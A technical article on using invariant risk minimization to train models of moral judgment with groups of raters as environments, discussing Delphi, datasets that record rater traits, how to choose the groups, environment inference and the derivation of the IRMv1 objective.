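# Invariant risk minimization across rater groups in moral judgment data

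## What the method is and why it might be applied to moral judgments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a machine learning model on data from several sources so that the model relies only on patterns that hold equally well in every source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method for models that do well on data resembling their training data but badly on other data. The sources it had in mind were places, times and measuring conditions, but they could also be groups of people. If raters in India, Brazil and the United States each label described acts as wrong or acceptable, IRM would push a model towards verdicts that do not depend on which group gave them.

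### How a model learns verdicts from labelled cases

A moral label is a person's recorded verdict on a described case, such as "wrong" or "acceptable". Moral models are trained on many such pairs of case and verdict. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built Delphi, a prominent model of this kind, by training a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million crowdsourced verdicts, most of them from educated white Americans. Delphi returns "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". On cases held out of training, its output matched the raters' labels 92.8% of the time.

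The usual training procedure is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools all the data and adjusts the model until its average error on the pool is as low as possible. What this rewards is easy to work out. Suppose that a share $q$ of raters calls a certain case wrong, and the model assigns the verdict "wrong" a probability $p$. With the standard error measure, cross-entropy, the average error on that case is

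$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

and this is smallest when $p=q$. So a perfectly trained model gives back the raters' own frequencies. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, make the same point about Delphi in words: the most one can expect from such a model is the spread of answers that a poll of the same population, at the same time, would have produced.

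The formula does not distinguish a rater's insight from a rater's prejudice, and it gives more weight to groups that supply more labels. Suppose group A supplies four fifths of the labels and 10% of its raters call some act wrong, while group B supplies the other fifth and 90% of its raters call it wrong. The pooled share is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9=0.26$. A model with no information about the rater will predict 26%, which describes neither group and is much closer to group A's 10%.

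Delphi shows both effects. It returns "it is normal", the American default, for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where people regard this as unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues also combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 social identities to make about 8,000 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with about 6% of those about socioeconomic status. Some of this disagreement is probably description rather than prejudice, since poor people lack many of these rights in many places. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2%. The remaining disagreement concerned groups such as homeless people and North Koreans, and the researchers suspect it comes from biases in the training data.

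### Cows, camels and environments

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the problem with ERM using a thought experiment about photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A network can reach very low training error by labeling green images as cows and beige images as camels, but it then fails on a clear picture of a cow on a beach. The green background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but that the label isn't supposed to depend on.

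Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping data from different sources separate instead of pooling it. Suppose that the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows in one and 90% of the cows in the other stand on pasture. For simplicity, suppose also that camels are as common as cows and stand on sand in the same proportions. Then a green background means "cow" with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. In the pooled data the probability is somewhere in between, so green looks like a reliable clue. Keeping the two sets of photographs separate shows that the strength of this clue varies by country, while the shape of the animal is an equally good clue in both. Each separate source of data is called an environment, and pooling discards the information about how environments differ. Arjovsky and colleagues give a real example in which the people who prepared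 the standard collection of handwritten digits shuffled its writers evenly between training and test data, and so lost any record of what stays the same from one writer to the next. Shuffling the raters in a moral dataset loses the same kind of information about raters.

A model first extracts a representation from each input, and a classifier then turns the representation into a label. IRM looks for a representation for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. A representation that contains only the animal's shape meets this condition. One that contains only the background does not, because the best classifier for the second country would give more weight to green than the best classifier for the first. An empty representation would also meet the condition if cows were equally common in both countries, so IRM selects for low error as well as invariance.

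The hope is that whatever is stable across the training environments will also be stable in new ones. Training on several environments to predict well in an unseen one is called domain generalization. It has to be tested on data from a new environment rather than, as is usual, on new cases from the training environments. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Testing it on more scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed this. Delphi's 92.8% comes from this weaker kind of test, on unseen cases from the same body of labels, so we can't tell from it whether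 Delphi learned a rule about right and wrong or a habit of those particular raters.

Moral data could easily contain a cue like the metal token. If one group's cases mention rupees and that group says "wrong" more often than the others, a model can predict the judgments fairly well from the mention of rupees.

### Why use groups of raters as environments

A rater group is a set of people who label cases and share a recorded trait such as country, language, religion or politics. The proposal is to treat each group's labelled cases as one environment. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which one speaker suggests something similar, using groups of people as environments for the sake of fairness. Those groups are made up of the people affected by a model's decisions, whereas rater groups are made up of the people who supply the labels.

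The argument for applying the method to moral judgments assumes that whether an act is wrong depends on the act and its circumstances, not on who is rating it. If a feature of a case makes it wrong, competent raters in any group should respond to that feature, so it should predict the label "wrong" in every group. If a feature predicts "wrong" in one group's labels but not in another's, at least one of the groups must be mislabeling those cases. A pattern that holds in only one group is therefore suspect, just as green became suspect once its connection with cows was found to vary.

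The argument allows manners to differ between countries. Delphi, for example, labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. Both verdicts can be correct for every rater, because the country is part of the description of the act. The argument does rule out a verdict on one fully described act being correct for a French rater and incorrect for a Vietnamese one. A moral relativist will reject that claim, and for a relativist the method has little use beyond prediction.

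Jiang and colleagues recount a similar idea from moral philosophy. In 1951, John Rawls suggested that a philosopher might present many moral scenarios to many people and look for common patterns in their answers. IRM would be one way to define "common" strictly, because a pattern would have to hold in each group separately, not just for a large majority in the pooled data.

The argument depends mainly on two assumptions, one of which is that the groups differ mostly in their errors. Talat and colleagues cite the abolition of slavery as a change that required disagreement with accepted views. In a set of moral labels from that period, one group might condemn slaveholding while the rest accept it. The connection between slaveholding and "wrong" would then be unstable across groups, so a method that discards unstable patterns would discard what the dissenting group had got right.

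The other assumption is that the groups do not share their errors, since the method cannot distinguish an error found in every group from a stable truth. Talat and colleagues mention hostility to Roma people, which is present in much of Europe and is the majority view in some areas. If the rater groups were European countries, that hostility could pass as invariant. Rawls saw a version of this problem and later held that principles of justice must correct what one gathers from people's judgments. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowdsourced morality picks up prejudices the crowd shares.

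The comparison with cows is also imperfect because the people who label moral cases differ between groups, and their own backgrounds may affect their verdicts. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), a theoretical comparison of ERM and IRM, assumes that a person labelling a cow attends to the animal and ignores the background of the photograph. What counts as a cow stays the same even when the photographs come from different countries. IRM can work on moral labels only if the relation between cases and verdicts is similar enough across groups, which is an empirical question.

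The shortcut is also harder to identify in moral judgments. Geirhos and colleagues remark that which rule counts as the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people mostly agree about it. They agree on the intended rule for recognizing cows, for example, but they dispute the one for moral verdicts.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Someone might use a model of this kind to predict the verdicts of a new population, to remove the bias of one group, or to track moral truth. With moral labels, these aims are distinct, and a model that achieves one may not achieve the others. In the cow example they coincide, because a model that works on the beach no longer has the pasture bias and is right about which animals are cows.

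Suppose a landlord refuses to let a flat to a Roma family, and raters in most of the training countries find this acceptable. Suppose also that raters in one of those countries are harsher towards Roma people than the rest, and that most people in a new country, whose labels were not used in training, find the refusal acceptable too. A model that predicts the new country's judgments well will output "acceptable". A model that ignores the peculiarities of the harshest country may still output "acceptable", because the milder countries agree about this case. If such discrimination is wrong, as Talat and colleagues hold, each model succeeds at its own task but gives the wrong moral answer.

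Prediction is the easiest of the three aims to check, because researchers can collect the new population's labels and count the matches. It is also the aim for which IRM has the most competing methods. Researchers who know something about the people whose verdicts they want to predict often keep the group differences that IRM discards. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that a model built around raters' demographic traits matched or beat several other models on ratings of offensiveness, politeness, toxicity and safety. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), a model uses a rater's profile to predict whether that rater's group finds a post more offensive than the general pool does, less offensive, or about the same. None of these are moral labels in the strict sense, but the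 lesson should carry over that discarding group differences makes most sense when researchers know very little about the population.

An easier approach would be to question an existing language model in the new population's language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open-weight models on moral cases in six languages and found that the verdicts changed with the language. The models generally came closest to the human answers in English, even where those answers came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of the other languages, so switching to a population's language does not reliably bring the verdicts closer to that population's.

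Removing a group's bias requires deciding what standard to measure it against. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) examined Wikipedia comments, each labelled by about ten raters, and split the raters into two groups by each of gender, age, language and education. The share of labels that called a comment toxic ranged from 11.8% to 16.9% across the groups. The title describes such differences as bias, but the figures don't show whether the stricter raters see too much toxicity or the more lenient ones too little. IRM doesn't determine this either, because it treats the instability across groups as the fault.

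There is no answer key for moral truth, though descriptions of a model's accuracy can easily imply one. In the preprint *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". The 2025 article accurately describes the same figure as a match with crowdworkers' labels, and adds that Delphi is meant to predict people's verdicts, not to prescribe a "moral truth". Talat and colleagues contrast moral questions with the well-known contest in which the average of a crowd's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. Those guesses could be checked by weighing the ox. An invariant verdict has no comparable check, so calling it true requires a further argument about why agreement between these particular groups should count as evidence.

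### How much direct evidence there is

No published experiment seems to have trained IRM on moral labels with rater groups as the environments. Two studies come close. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) applies IRM to toxicity labels on online comments, but its identity groups are those that annotators assigned to the comments, not the annotators' own. *The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect* (2022) looks for features whose relation to the label stays similar across environments that each produced and annotated their own data, and uses those features to discard outlying annotators, but its labels record emotions. For now, any claim about how IRM would behave on moral judgments is an inference from the mathematics or from experiments on other kinds of labels.

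## Choosing the rater groups and the data

Applying IRM to moral verdicts requires data that record who gave each verdict, with enough verdicts from each rater group to tell a pattern from chance. The researcher also has to decide which trait defines the groups, since IRM can remove only prejudices that differ between the groups.

### Datasets that record the rater

*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduces UniMoral, a dataset built because much earlier work assumes that only one action in a dilemma is moral and ignores who is deciding. UniMoral holds 488 dilemmas, each in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. A language model wrote 288 of them, modeled on 16 dilemmas from psychological tests, such as whether a man should steal a drug that might save his dying wife. The other 200 come from Reddit forums where people ask strangers to judge their conduct,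 and a language model rephrased them. For each dilemma, the rater chooses between two possible actions.

Three raters in each language judged every dilemma, for 18 choices per dilemma and 8,784 in total. (The main text of the paper gives a total of 5,256, but the paper's counts per language add up to 8,784.) Kumar and Jurgens recruited the raters through the survey platform Prolific and had them complete two questionnaires. The second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) measures how much weight a person gives to care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The Values Survey Module covers cultural attitudes such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. A researcher could group the raters by language, by nationality or by the moral values they profess.

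The groups contain fewer raters than the totals suggest. Some raters answered a long series of questions about each of seven dilemmas, while others only picked an action for each of thirty. Dividing the number of choices by these workloads gives about 83 raters of the first kind and 29 of the second in each language, and those 29 supplied 60% of the choices. An environment called "Hindi" would therefore mostly reflect the views of about thirty Hindi speakers recruited through Prolific.

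UniMoral's labels also record which action raters would choose rather than which they consider wrong, and a person may choose to shield a relative while believing it wrong. To get "wrong" and "acceptable" labels, a researcher would have to treat the rejected action as wrong, although the rater may consider both acceptable. Kumar and Jurgens report that choices divide almost equally between the first and second actions, and they interpret this as evidence that preferences vary. The even split is weak evidence of disagreement, because raters who agreed completely would also produce it if the favoured action came first half the time.

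Other datasets have more raters per case, but the raters judged texts instead of the morality of an act. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments. The countries form eight regions, and each of the 4,554 comments has at least three ratings from every region. These raters also completed the MFQ-2. DICES-350 consists of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) describes this dataset and analyses the labels of 104 American raters, who each judged the safety of all 350 conversations. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* uses Wikipedia comments that raters labelled for personal attacks, aggression and toxicity.

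| Dataset | Cases and question | Recorded rater groups | Labels per case | Do groups share cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMoral | 488 dilemmas: which of two actions would you choose? | 6 languages | 18, or 3 per language | Yes, in translation |
| D3CODE | 4,554 comments: how offensive? | 8 regions, 21 countries | At least 24, or 3 per region | Yes, all in English |
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations: safe or unsafe? | 5 racial or ethnic groups, 3 age groups, 2 genders | 104 | Yes, all in English |
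| Wikipedia comments | Is it an attack, aggressive or toxic? | 2 groups each by gender, age, education and first language | About 10 | Partly |

Three labels per group are too few to establish what a group thinks about a single case. Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups would call some act wrong. The chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters call it wrong is

$$3\times0.3^2\times0.7+0.3^3\approx0.22.$$

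The two groups' majorities then disagree with probability $2\times0.22\times0.78$, or about a third, although the groups hold identical views. This matters for anyone who reduces each group's labels to a majority verdict before training. Farid and colleagues reduce UniMoral's labels this way when they score language models against it. Training on the individual labels is safer because the errors average out over many cases.

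### Shared cases and separate cases

In a shared-item design, every rater group labels the same cases. In a separate-item design, each group labels its own. The difference between them is easiest to see by splitting each environment's data into two factors. If $x$ is a case, $y$ a verdict and $e$ a rater group, then

$$P_e(x,y)=P_e(x)\,P_e(y\mid x).$$

The first factor describes which cases the group receives. The second is the group's labelling rule, which describes how the probability that the group calls a case wrong depends on the case's content.

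In a shared-item design, every group judges the same cases. Any difference in verdicts that is too large for chance must then come from the raters, or from something that changes how they read the case. In a separate-item design, both the cases and the raters vary, and their effects are hard to tell apart. Suppose that two groups agree completely about lying, with 90% of each calling a serious lie wrong and 20% calling a white lie wrong. Group A's cases about lying are 70% serious lies and group B's are 30%. The share of "wrong" verdicts is then $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$ in group A and $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2=0.41$ in group B. Someone who looked only at the topic would wrongly conclude that group A takes lying far more seriously.

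A researcher could easily run into this problem by combining existing datasets, such as ETHICS, a set of moral cases with English-language labels, and CMoralEval, whose cases and labels are Chinese. Treated as an English-speaking and a Chinese environment, the two would clearly differ in more than their raters' moral outlook. When Farid and colleagues tested language models on both, the models' accuracy score (F1, for which 1 is perfect) reached 0.93 in English on the part of ETHICS that covers everyday morality, but did not rise above 0.51 in any language on CMoralEval.

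Still, separate items have an advantage over shared items for IRM. In the lies example, the feature "this case involves a lie" predicts "wrong" at different rates in the two groups, while "this is a serious lie" predicts it at the same rate in both. A method that selects stable patterns would use the second feature rather than the first, just as it would use the shape of a cow rather than the pasture.

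When all rater groups label the same items, IRM can learn only from disagreement between the groups. If they all had the same labelling rule, their environments would be identical and IRM would have no instability to detect. It therefore misses shortcuts built into the items themselves. In UniMoral, for example, a language model wrote or rephrased every dilemma and both actions. If it tended to describe the more respectable action in more words, text length would predict the choice in all six languages, and IRM would treat length as invariant.

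The best design for IRM would probably combine the two, using a core set of cases shared by all groups to measure differences in labelling rules and extra cases from each group's own surroundings to vary the incidental features. None of the four datasets in the table has this structure.

Raters in different languages also judge the same case only if the translations match. Kumar and Jurgens produced the other five versions of UniMoral from the English one with a machine translation system, then checked them by hand. In one dilemma, a police officer can arrest his cousin on thin evidence or hold off and keep investigating, which may lead to more victims but protects a man who may be innocent. In the Chinese version they print, the second option mentions only the added victims and the loss of public trust. It omits holding off and the cousin's possible innocence, both of which the Russian version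 keeps. If the Chinese raters saw this wording, more of them would presumably have picked the arrest, and the result would look like a Chinese preference for duty over family.

In UniMoral, people answered natively in each language, but the dilemmas they judged were translated. Translation could therefore still explain some of the differences between languages, although Farid and colleagues argue that the native answers rule it out. One check would be to have bilingual raters judge both versions of the same case. If their verdicts change with the language, at least part of the difference between the groups comes from the text or from the language of reading.

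Using one language for everybody avoids translation, but some raters may misread the text. Davani and colleagues showed English comments to all their D3CODE raters and accepted only people who reported a high level of English. Raters could mark comments they did not understand. Those in North America marked 6% of comments, compared with 2% in the region that comprises China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The East Asian raters are unlikely to have understood American internet arguments better than the North American raters did, so some of them probably rated comments they had misread. Such ratings would look like a regional difference in what people find offensive. As Davani and colleagues acknowledge, the language requirement also means that the raters may not resemble their compatriots.

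### Which trait to split on

Random assignment, the simplest way to form rater groups, gives IRM no more information than ordinary training on the pooled data. Random halves of a rater pool have the same labelling rule except for chance differences. If a mention of rupees predicts "wrong" 70% of the time in the whole pool, it will do so about 70% of the time in each half. The same holds for every other feature, good or bad, so all of them look stable. A useful split has to produce groups in which the bad features predict the labels differently.

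Chance differences between groups can also cause problems in a small dataset. If 52 of the 104 raters in DICES-350 call a conversation unsafe, the share who do so will typically differ by about ten percentage points between two random halves of the pool. A method that treated such gaps as real group differences would discard features for no reason.

Prabhakaran and colleagues compare real rater groups with random ones. They compute how well the members of a group agree with each other and divide this by how well they agree with everyone else. A value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with other raters. They then shuffle the raters' recorded traits many times and count how often a random group of the same size scores as high as the real one. Running this test before training would show whether a proposed split groups like-minded raters any better than a random split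 does.

For DICES-350, a split by age or by gender fails the test. Among the racial and ethnic groups, only Latine raters agree with each other significantly more than with outsiders, with a score of 1.14. When race and gender are combined, white men score 1.26 and choose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, while Asian women score 0.54, meaning they agree with outsiders more than with one another. But the dataset has only nine white men and nine Asian women, so these figures could change with a few more raters. Finer groups give IRM more environments to compare but fewer labels in each.

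Which traits matter also depends on what people are judging. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* compares groups only on comments that both labelled, and finds the widest gaps between native and non-native speakers of English.

| Share of labels that are positive (%) | Personal attack | Aggression | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 16.0 / 18.7 | 17.7 / 21.4 | 12.1 / 16.4 |
| Under 30 / over 30 | 15.8 / 18.5 | 17.8 / 20.9 | 12.5 / 15.1 |
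| No degree / degree | 17.6 / 15.8 | 20.3 / 17.6 | 15.2 / 12.6 |
| Native / non-native speakers | 20.0 / 14.4 | 23.2 / 16.1 | 16.9 / 11.8 |

The table doesn't show why the groups differ. Non-native speakers may be more tolerant, or they may miss insults that a native speaker would catch. A gap can also be caused by a trait other than the one in the row. In the same study's joint analysis of all four traits, education has no significant effect on how individual raters depart from the majority, despite the gap in the raw rates. Perhaps the raters with degrees were more often non-native speakers or younger. Splitting these data by education could then produce environments that really differ in language or age.

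Country and region are natural choices for predicting verdicts in a new country, but they may account for little of the variation between people. Davani, Díaz and colleagues, in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), analysed the D3CODE ratings and found that differences between individuals explain 39.5% of the variance, differences between countries 2.9% and differences between regions 0.7%. Even so, 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differ significantly, with the highest average ratings in the Arab countries and Latin America.

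Davani and colleagues also examined the moral concerns behind the ratings. They split each person's score for Care (concern about harm to others) into the average for that person's country and the person's deviation from it. People who scored one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive on a five-point scale, a highly significant effect. The country's average had no significant effect. Davani and colleagues conclude that individual moral concerns shape ratings more than national ones do.

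The coefficients support this conclusion less well than the shares of variance do. The estimate for the national average of Care was 0.27, larger than the individual estimate but not significant (p = 0.087). For Purity, both estimates were 0.05. The individual effect is bound to be more precise because there were 4,309 people but only 21 countries. The result is compatible with national concerns mattering just as much per point as individual ones but varying less.

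The shares of variance also appear to measure only how high the ratings of a person, country or region run in general. The equivalent for moral labels is a severity difference, meaning that some groups say "wrong" more often overall. Two countries could have the same average and still disagree sharply about particular comments. Disagreement about particular comments is more informative for IRM, because it shows which features of a case have an unstable connection with the verdict. In D3CODE, raters disagreed most about comments that mention social groups such as Muslims or transgender people, so a split by country might reveal more on those comments than the 2.9% share suggests.

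A researcher can also group people by their moral values, regardless of where those people live. Davani and colleagues sorted the D3CODE raters into six clusters by their answers to the MFQ-2, and none of the clusters coincided with a region. One cluster, whose members care little about purity, scored 1.46 on the measure of cohesion that Prabhakaran and colleagues use. Another, whose members agreed least with the questionnaire's moral statements, scored 0.75. The regions scored between 1.00 and 1.36. If a verdict holds across clusters, people with different professed values agree on it, which is closer to the purpose of the method than agreement between countries. The clusters must be based only on the questionnaire, because if the researcher also used the moral labels to form them, the groups would differ in their verdicts by construction.

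The evidence that professed values predict moral choices is mixed. Kumar and Jurgens gave three small language models a rater's MFQ-2 scores and asked them to predict which action that rater chose. The models did not do significantly better than chance. They were not trained on the task and had at most 8 billion parameters, so a better predictor might still reveal a connection.

### Letting an algorithm find the groups

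If no recorded trait gives a useful split, an algorithm can look for one. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) builds on the observation that an ordinary model that relies on a shortcut will make systematic mistakes, which show where the shortcut fails. Its method, EIIL, has three steps.

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data by ordinary ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and give each labelled example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. Adjust these probabilities until the model's output is as unstable as possible across the two.
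3. Keep the resulting environments fixed and train a new model from scratch with an invariant method such as IRM.

"Unstable" has a definite meaning in the second step. Let $\Phi(x)$ be what the reference model extracts from a case, and let $y$ be 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "acceptable". A representation is invariant if a given value of $\Phi(x)$ goes with the same share of "wrong" labels in both environments. The amount by which it fails is

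$$\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x),e_1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x),e_2]\big)^2.$$

In practice, EIIL maximizes a version of the IRMv1 penalty. Creager and colleagues prove that for two classes this also maximizes the quantity above, with cases sorted into bins by the model's output.

The procedure works well when the reference model has learned the shortcut. Creager and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but mostly predicts the opposite label in the test. ERM scored 13.8%, IRM with the original environments 65.5%, and EIIL, which inferred its environments, 68.4%. In a collection of bird photographs, EIIL placed most of the photographs with unusual backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land, in one environment. This raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 60.3% to 78.7%, although the final step replaced IRM with a method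 that minimizes the worst group's error. With the same replacement, accuracy on the worst-served group in a set of toxicity labels rose from 61.6% to 67.0%.

EIIL fails when the reference model already relies on the right feature. The digit labels contain deliberate errors, and when Creager and colleagues reduced the error rate to below 10%, shape predicted the labels better than colour did. ERM then learned shape, but the inferred environments made shape look unstable, so the new model learned to avoid the feature it should have used. Using EIIL therefore requires some reason to think that ordinary training has learned the wrong feature, and people may disagree about whether it has when the labels are moral verdicts.

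Creager and colleagues did not test moral labels, but the formula can be applied to them. Suppose that two groups of 50 raters judge the same case, and 45 raters (90%) in one group and 35 (70%) in the other call it wrong. Splitting by group gives an instability of $(0.9-0.7)^2=0.04$. Putting all 80 "wrong" labels in one environment and all 20 "acceptable" labels in the other gives $(1-0)^2=1$, the highest possible value. The representation does not prevent this split, because the text of the case is the same for every rater. The algorithm would therefore separate the labels by verdict and spread each rater's labels over both environments. No invariant method could learn anything from these environments, because the environment alone would determine the verdict.

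In the toxicity experiment, the split separated the examples that the reference model got right from those it got wrong. On moral labels, the same split would put everyone who disagreed with the predicted majority in the second environment, including careless raters, people facing a hard case, and principled dissenters such as abolitionists among slaveholders.

A simple repair would be to assign each rater, rather than each label, to an environment. DICES-350 would then need 104 assignments instead of 36,400. But the reference model outputs only one number per case, the predicted probability of "wrong". If it gives lies and disrespect to parents the same probability, the algorithm can't distinguish a rater who condemns every lie and excuses disrespect to parents from one who does the reverse. It can distinguish raters who say "wrong" more often than the rest, so the inferred groups would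 mainly separate strict raters from lenient ones. Measuring instability on the model's internal features instead of its output might reveal disagreements about particular topics.

Researchers also can't recruit a new inferred group to test the model, because inferred groups aren't populations that anyone can find again. Creager and colleagues infer only two environments, and they note that IRM's guarantees assume many. For moral labels, recorded traits therefore seem the better starting point, and researchers can then use inference to check whether those traits miss an important division.

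| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cases | Differences in verdicts cannot come from different topics | Quirks common to all the cases pass as invariant |
| Separate cases | Varied circumstances can expose shortcuts | Differing topics look like moral difference |
| Translated cases | People read their own language | Translation errors look like a group's opinion |
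| One language for all | Everyone reads the same words | Some raters misread, and others cannot take part |
| Split by country or region | Fits the aim of predicting verdicts in a new country | Explains under 4% of the variance in D3CODE ratings |
| Split by age, gender, race or education | Several datasets record these traits | The useful trait changes with the task, and combined groups get very small |
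| Split by professed moral values | Looks for agreement between people of different outlook | Requires a questionnaire, and some clusters barely hold together |
| Random split | Provides a baseline for judging other splits | Gives identical environments apart from chance |
| Groups from an algorithm | Needs no recorded trait | Tends to separate verdicts, or strict raters from lenient ones |

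## Writing the training objective

Training a model with IRM requires a loss function that is low when the model predicts well and relies only on stable patterns. Arjovsky and colleagues begin with an exact condition, but it is too hard to optimize directly, so they derive an approximation, IRMv1, that ordinary training software can minimize.

### The two-level problem

Let $e$ be a rater group, $X^e$ a case from that group's data, and $Y^e$ a verdict that one of its members gave on the case, with 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "acceptable". Applying the representation $\Phi$ and then the classifier $w$ gives the whole model, $w\circ\Phi$. Its risk in group $e$ is its average error there,

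$$R^e(w\circ\Phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(w(\Phi(X^e)),\,Y^e\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is an error measure such as cross-entropy. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training groups, IRM is the problem

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}.$$

The sum is ordinary error minimization, except that every group counts equally, however many labels it supplied. The constraint holds only if no alternative classifier $\bar w$ on the same representation would have a lower error than $w$ in any group. The problem has two levels because checking the constraint requires a separate minimization for each group, and the solutions change whenever training changes $\Phi$.

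For cross-entropy and squared error, the constraint has a simpler equivalent. The best prediction for a set of cases that look identical to the classifier is their average label. One classifier can therefore be the best in two groups $e$ and $e'$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every value $h$ that the representation takes in both. With verdicts coded as 0 and 1, this means that the groups must call equal shares of those cases wrong.

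In the earlier example about lying, a representation that contains only the topic fails this condition because the shares are 69% in group A and 41% in group B. One that contains the severity of the lie meets it because the shares are 90% for serious lies and 20% for white lies in both groups.

### An example with two noise levels

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three quantities, each generated from the one before:

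$$X_1\leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N(0,1).$$

Here $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. For a moral version, let $X_1$ be the harm in a case, $Y$ how strongly a rater condemns it, and $X_2$ the anger in a comment that the rater writes afterwards. Harm is a cause of the condemnation and anger is an effect of it. Suppose that $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one rater group and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction in each group then has these coefficients:

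| Predict $Y$ from | Coefficients when $\sigma^2=10$ | Coefficients when $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 1 | 1 |
| Anger only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | harm 0.091, anger 0.909 | harm 0.048, anger 0.952 |

Only the coefficient in the first row is the same in both groups, because it comes from the equation for $Y$, in which harm always has a weight of 1. The weight on anger differs because the comment records condemnation with the same amount of noise in both groups, which makes it a more reliable measure of condemnation in the group where condemnation varies more.

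ERM on pooled data from the two groups, which are equally large, gives harm a weight of 0.06 and anger a weight of 0.94. Its mean squared error is 0.92 in the first group and 0.96 in the second. The invariant rule, which predicts condemnation from harm alone, has errors of 10 and 20. In a third group with $\sigma^2=10$ whose members write no comments, so that $X_2$ is always 0, the ERM rule's error rises to 18.8 while the invariant rule's error is still 10. If $X_2$ were always a million, the ERM rule would be useless. Choosing the invariant rule therefore means accepting much larger errors on familiar groups to protect against a change in an unfamiliar one. This protection also requires condemnation to depend on harm in the same way everywhere, which may not be true of moral verdicts.

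### From the constraint to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the constraint with a penalty, $\lambda\,\mathbb{D}(w,\Phi,e)$, which they add to each group's error. Here $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier for group $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy.

The obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the group's best classifier. Suppose that the representation passes on harm unchanged and multiplies anger by a number $c$, so that $c=0$ removes the shortcut. Let $w$ be the invariant rule, with weights of 1 and 0. In the group with $\sigma^2=10$, the best weight on anger is 0.909, so the best weight on the rescaled anger is $0.909/c$. The squared distance is

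$$(1-0.091)^2+(0.909/c)^2\approx0.83\,(1+1/c^2).$$

This distance is about 83 when $c=0.1$, 1.7 when $c=1$ and 0.83 when $c=10$. Training that lowers the penalty step by step would therefore make $c$ larger and strengthen the shortcut. The distance is zero only when $c$ is exactly 0, which gradual training cannot approach.

A better measure is how steeply the group's error changes as one adjusts $w$, because this slope is zero at the best classifier. For squared error and a linear classifier, it leads to the penalty

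$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\big\|\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e]\big\|^2.$$

In the example, this equals $100c^2$ for the first group and $400c^2$ for the second. Both shrink smoothly to zero as the shortcut disappears.

There is still a loophole. If one multiplies every output of $\Phi$ by 0.01 and every weight in $w$ by 100, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing $w$ in advance. This does not restrict the model, because the representation can absorb any invertible change that one would have made to the classifier. For linear models they prove that a single number, $w=1$, is enough. The representation then outputs one score per case, which is already the prediction, and the objective becomes

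$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].\qquad\text{(IRMv1)}$$

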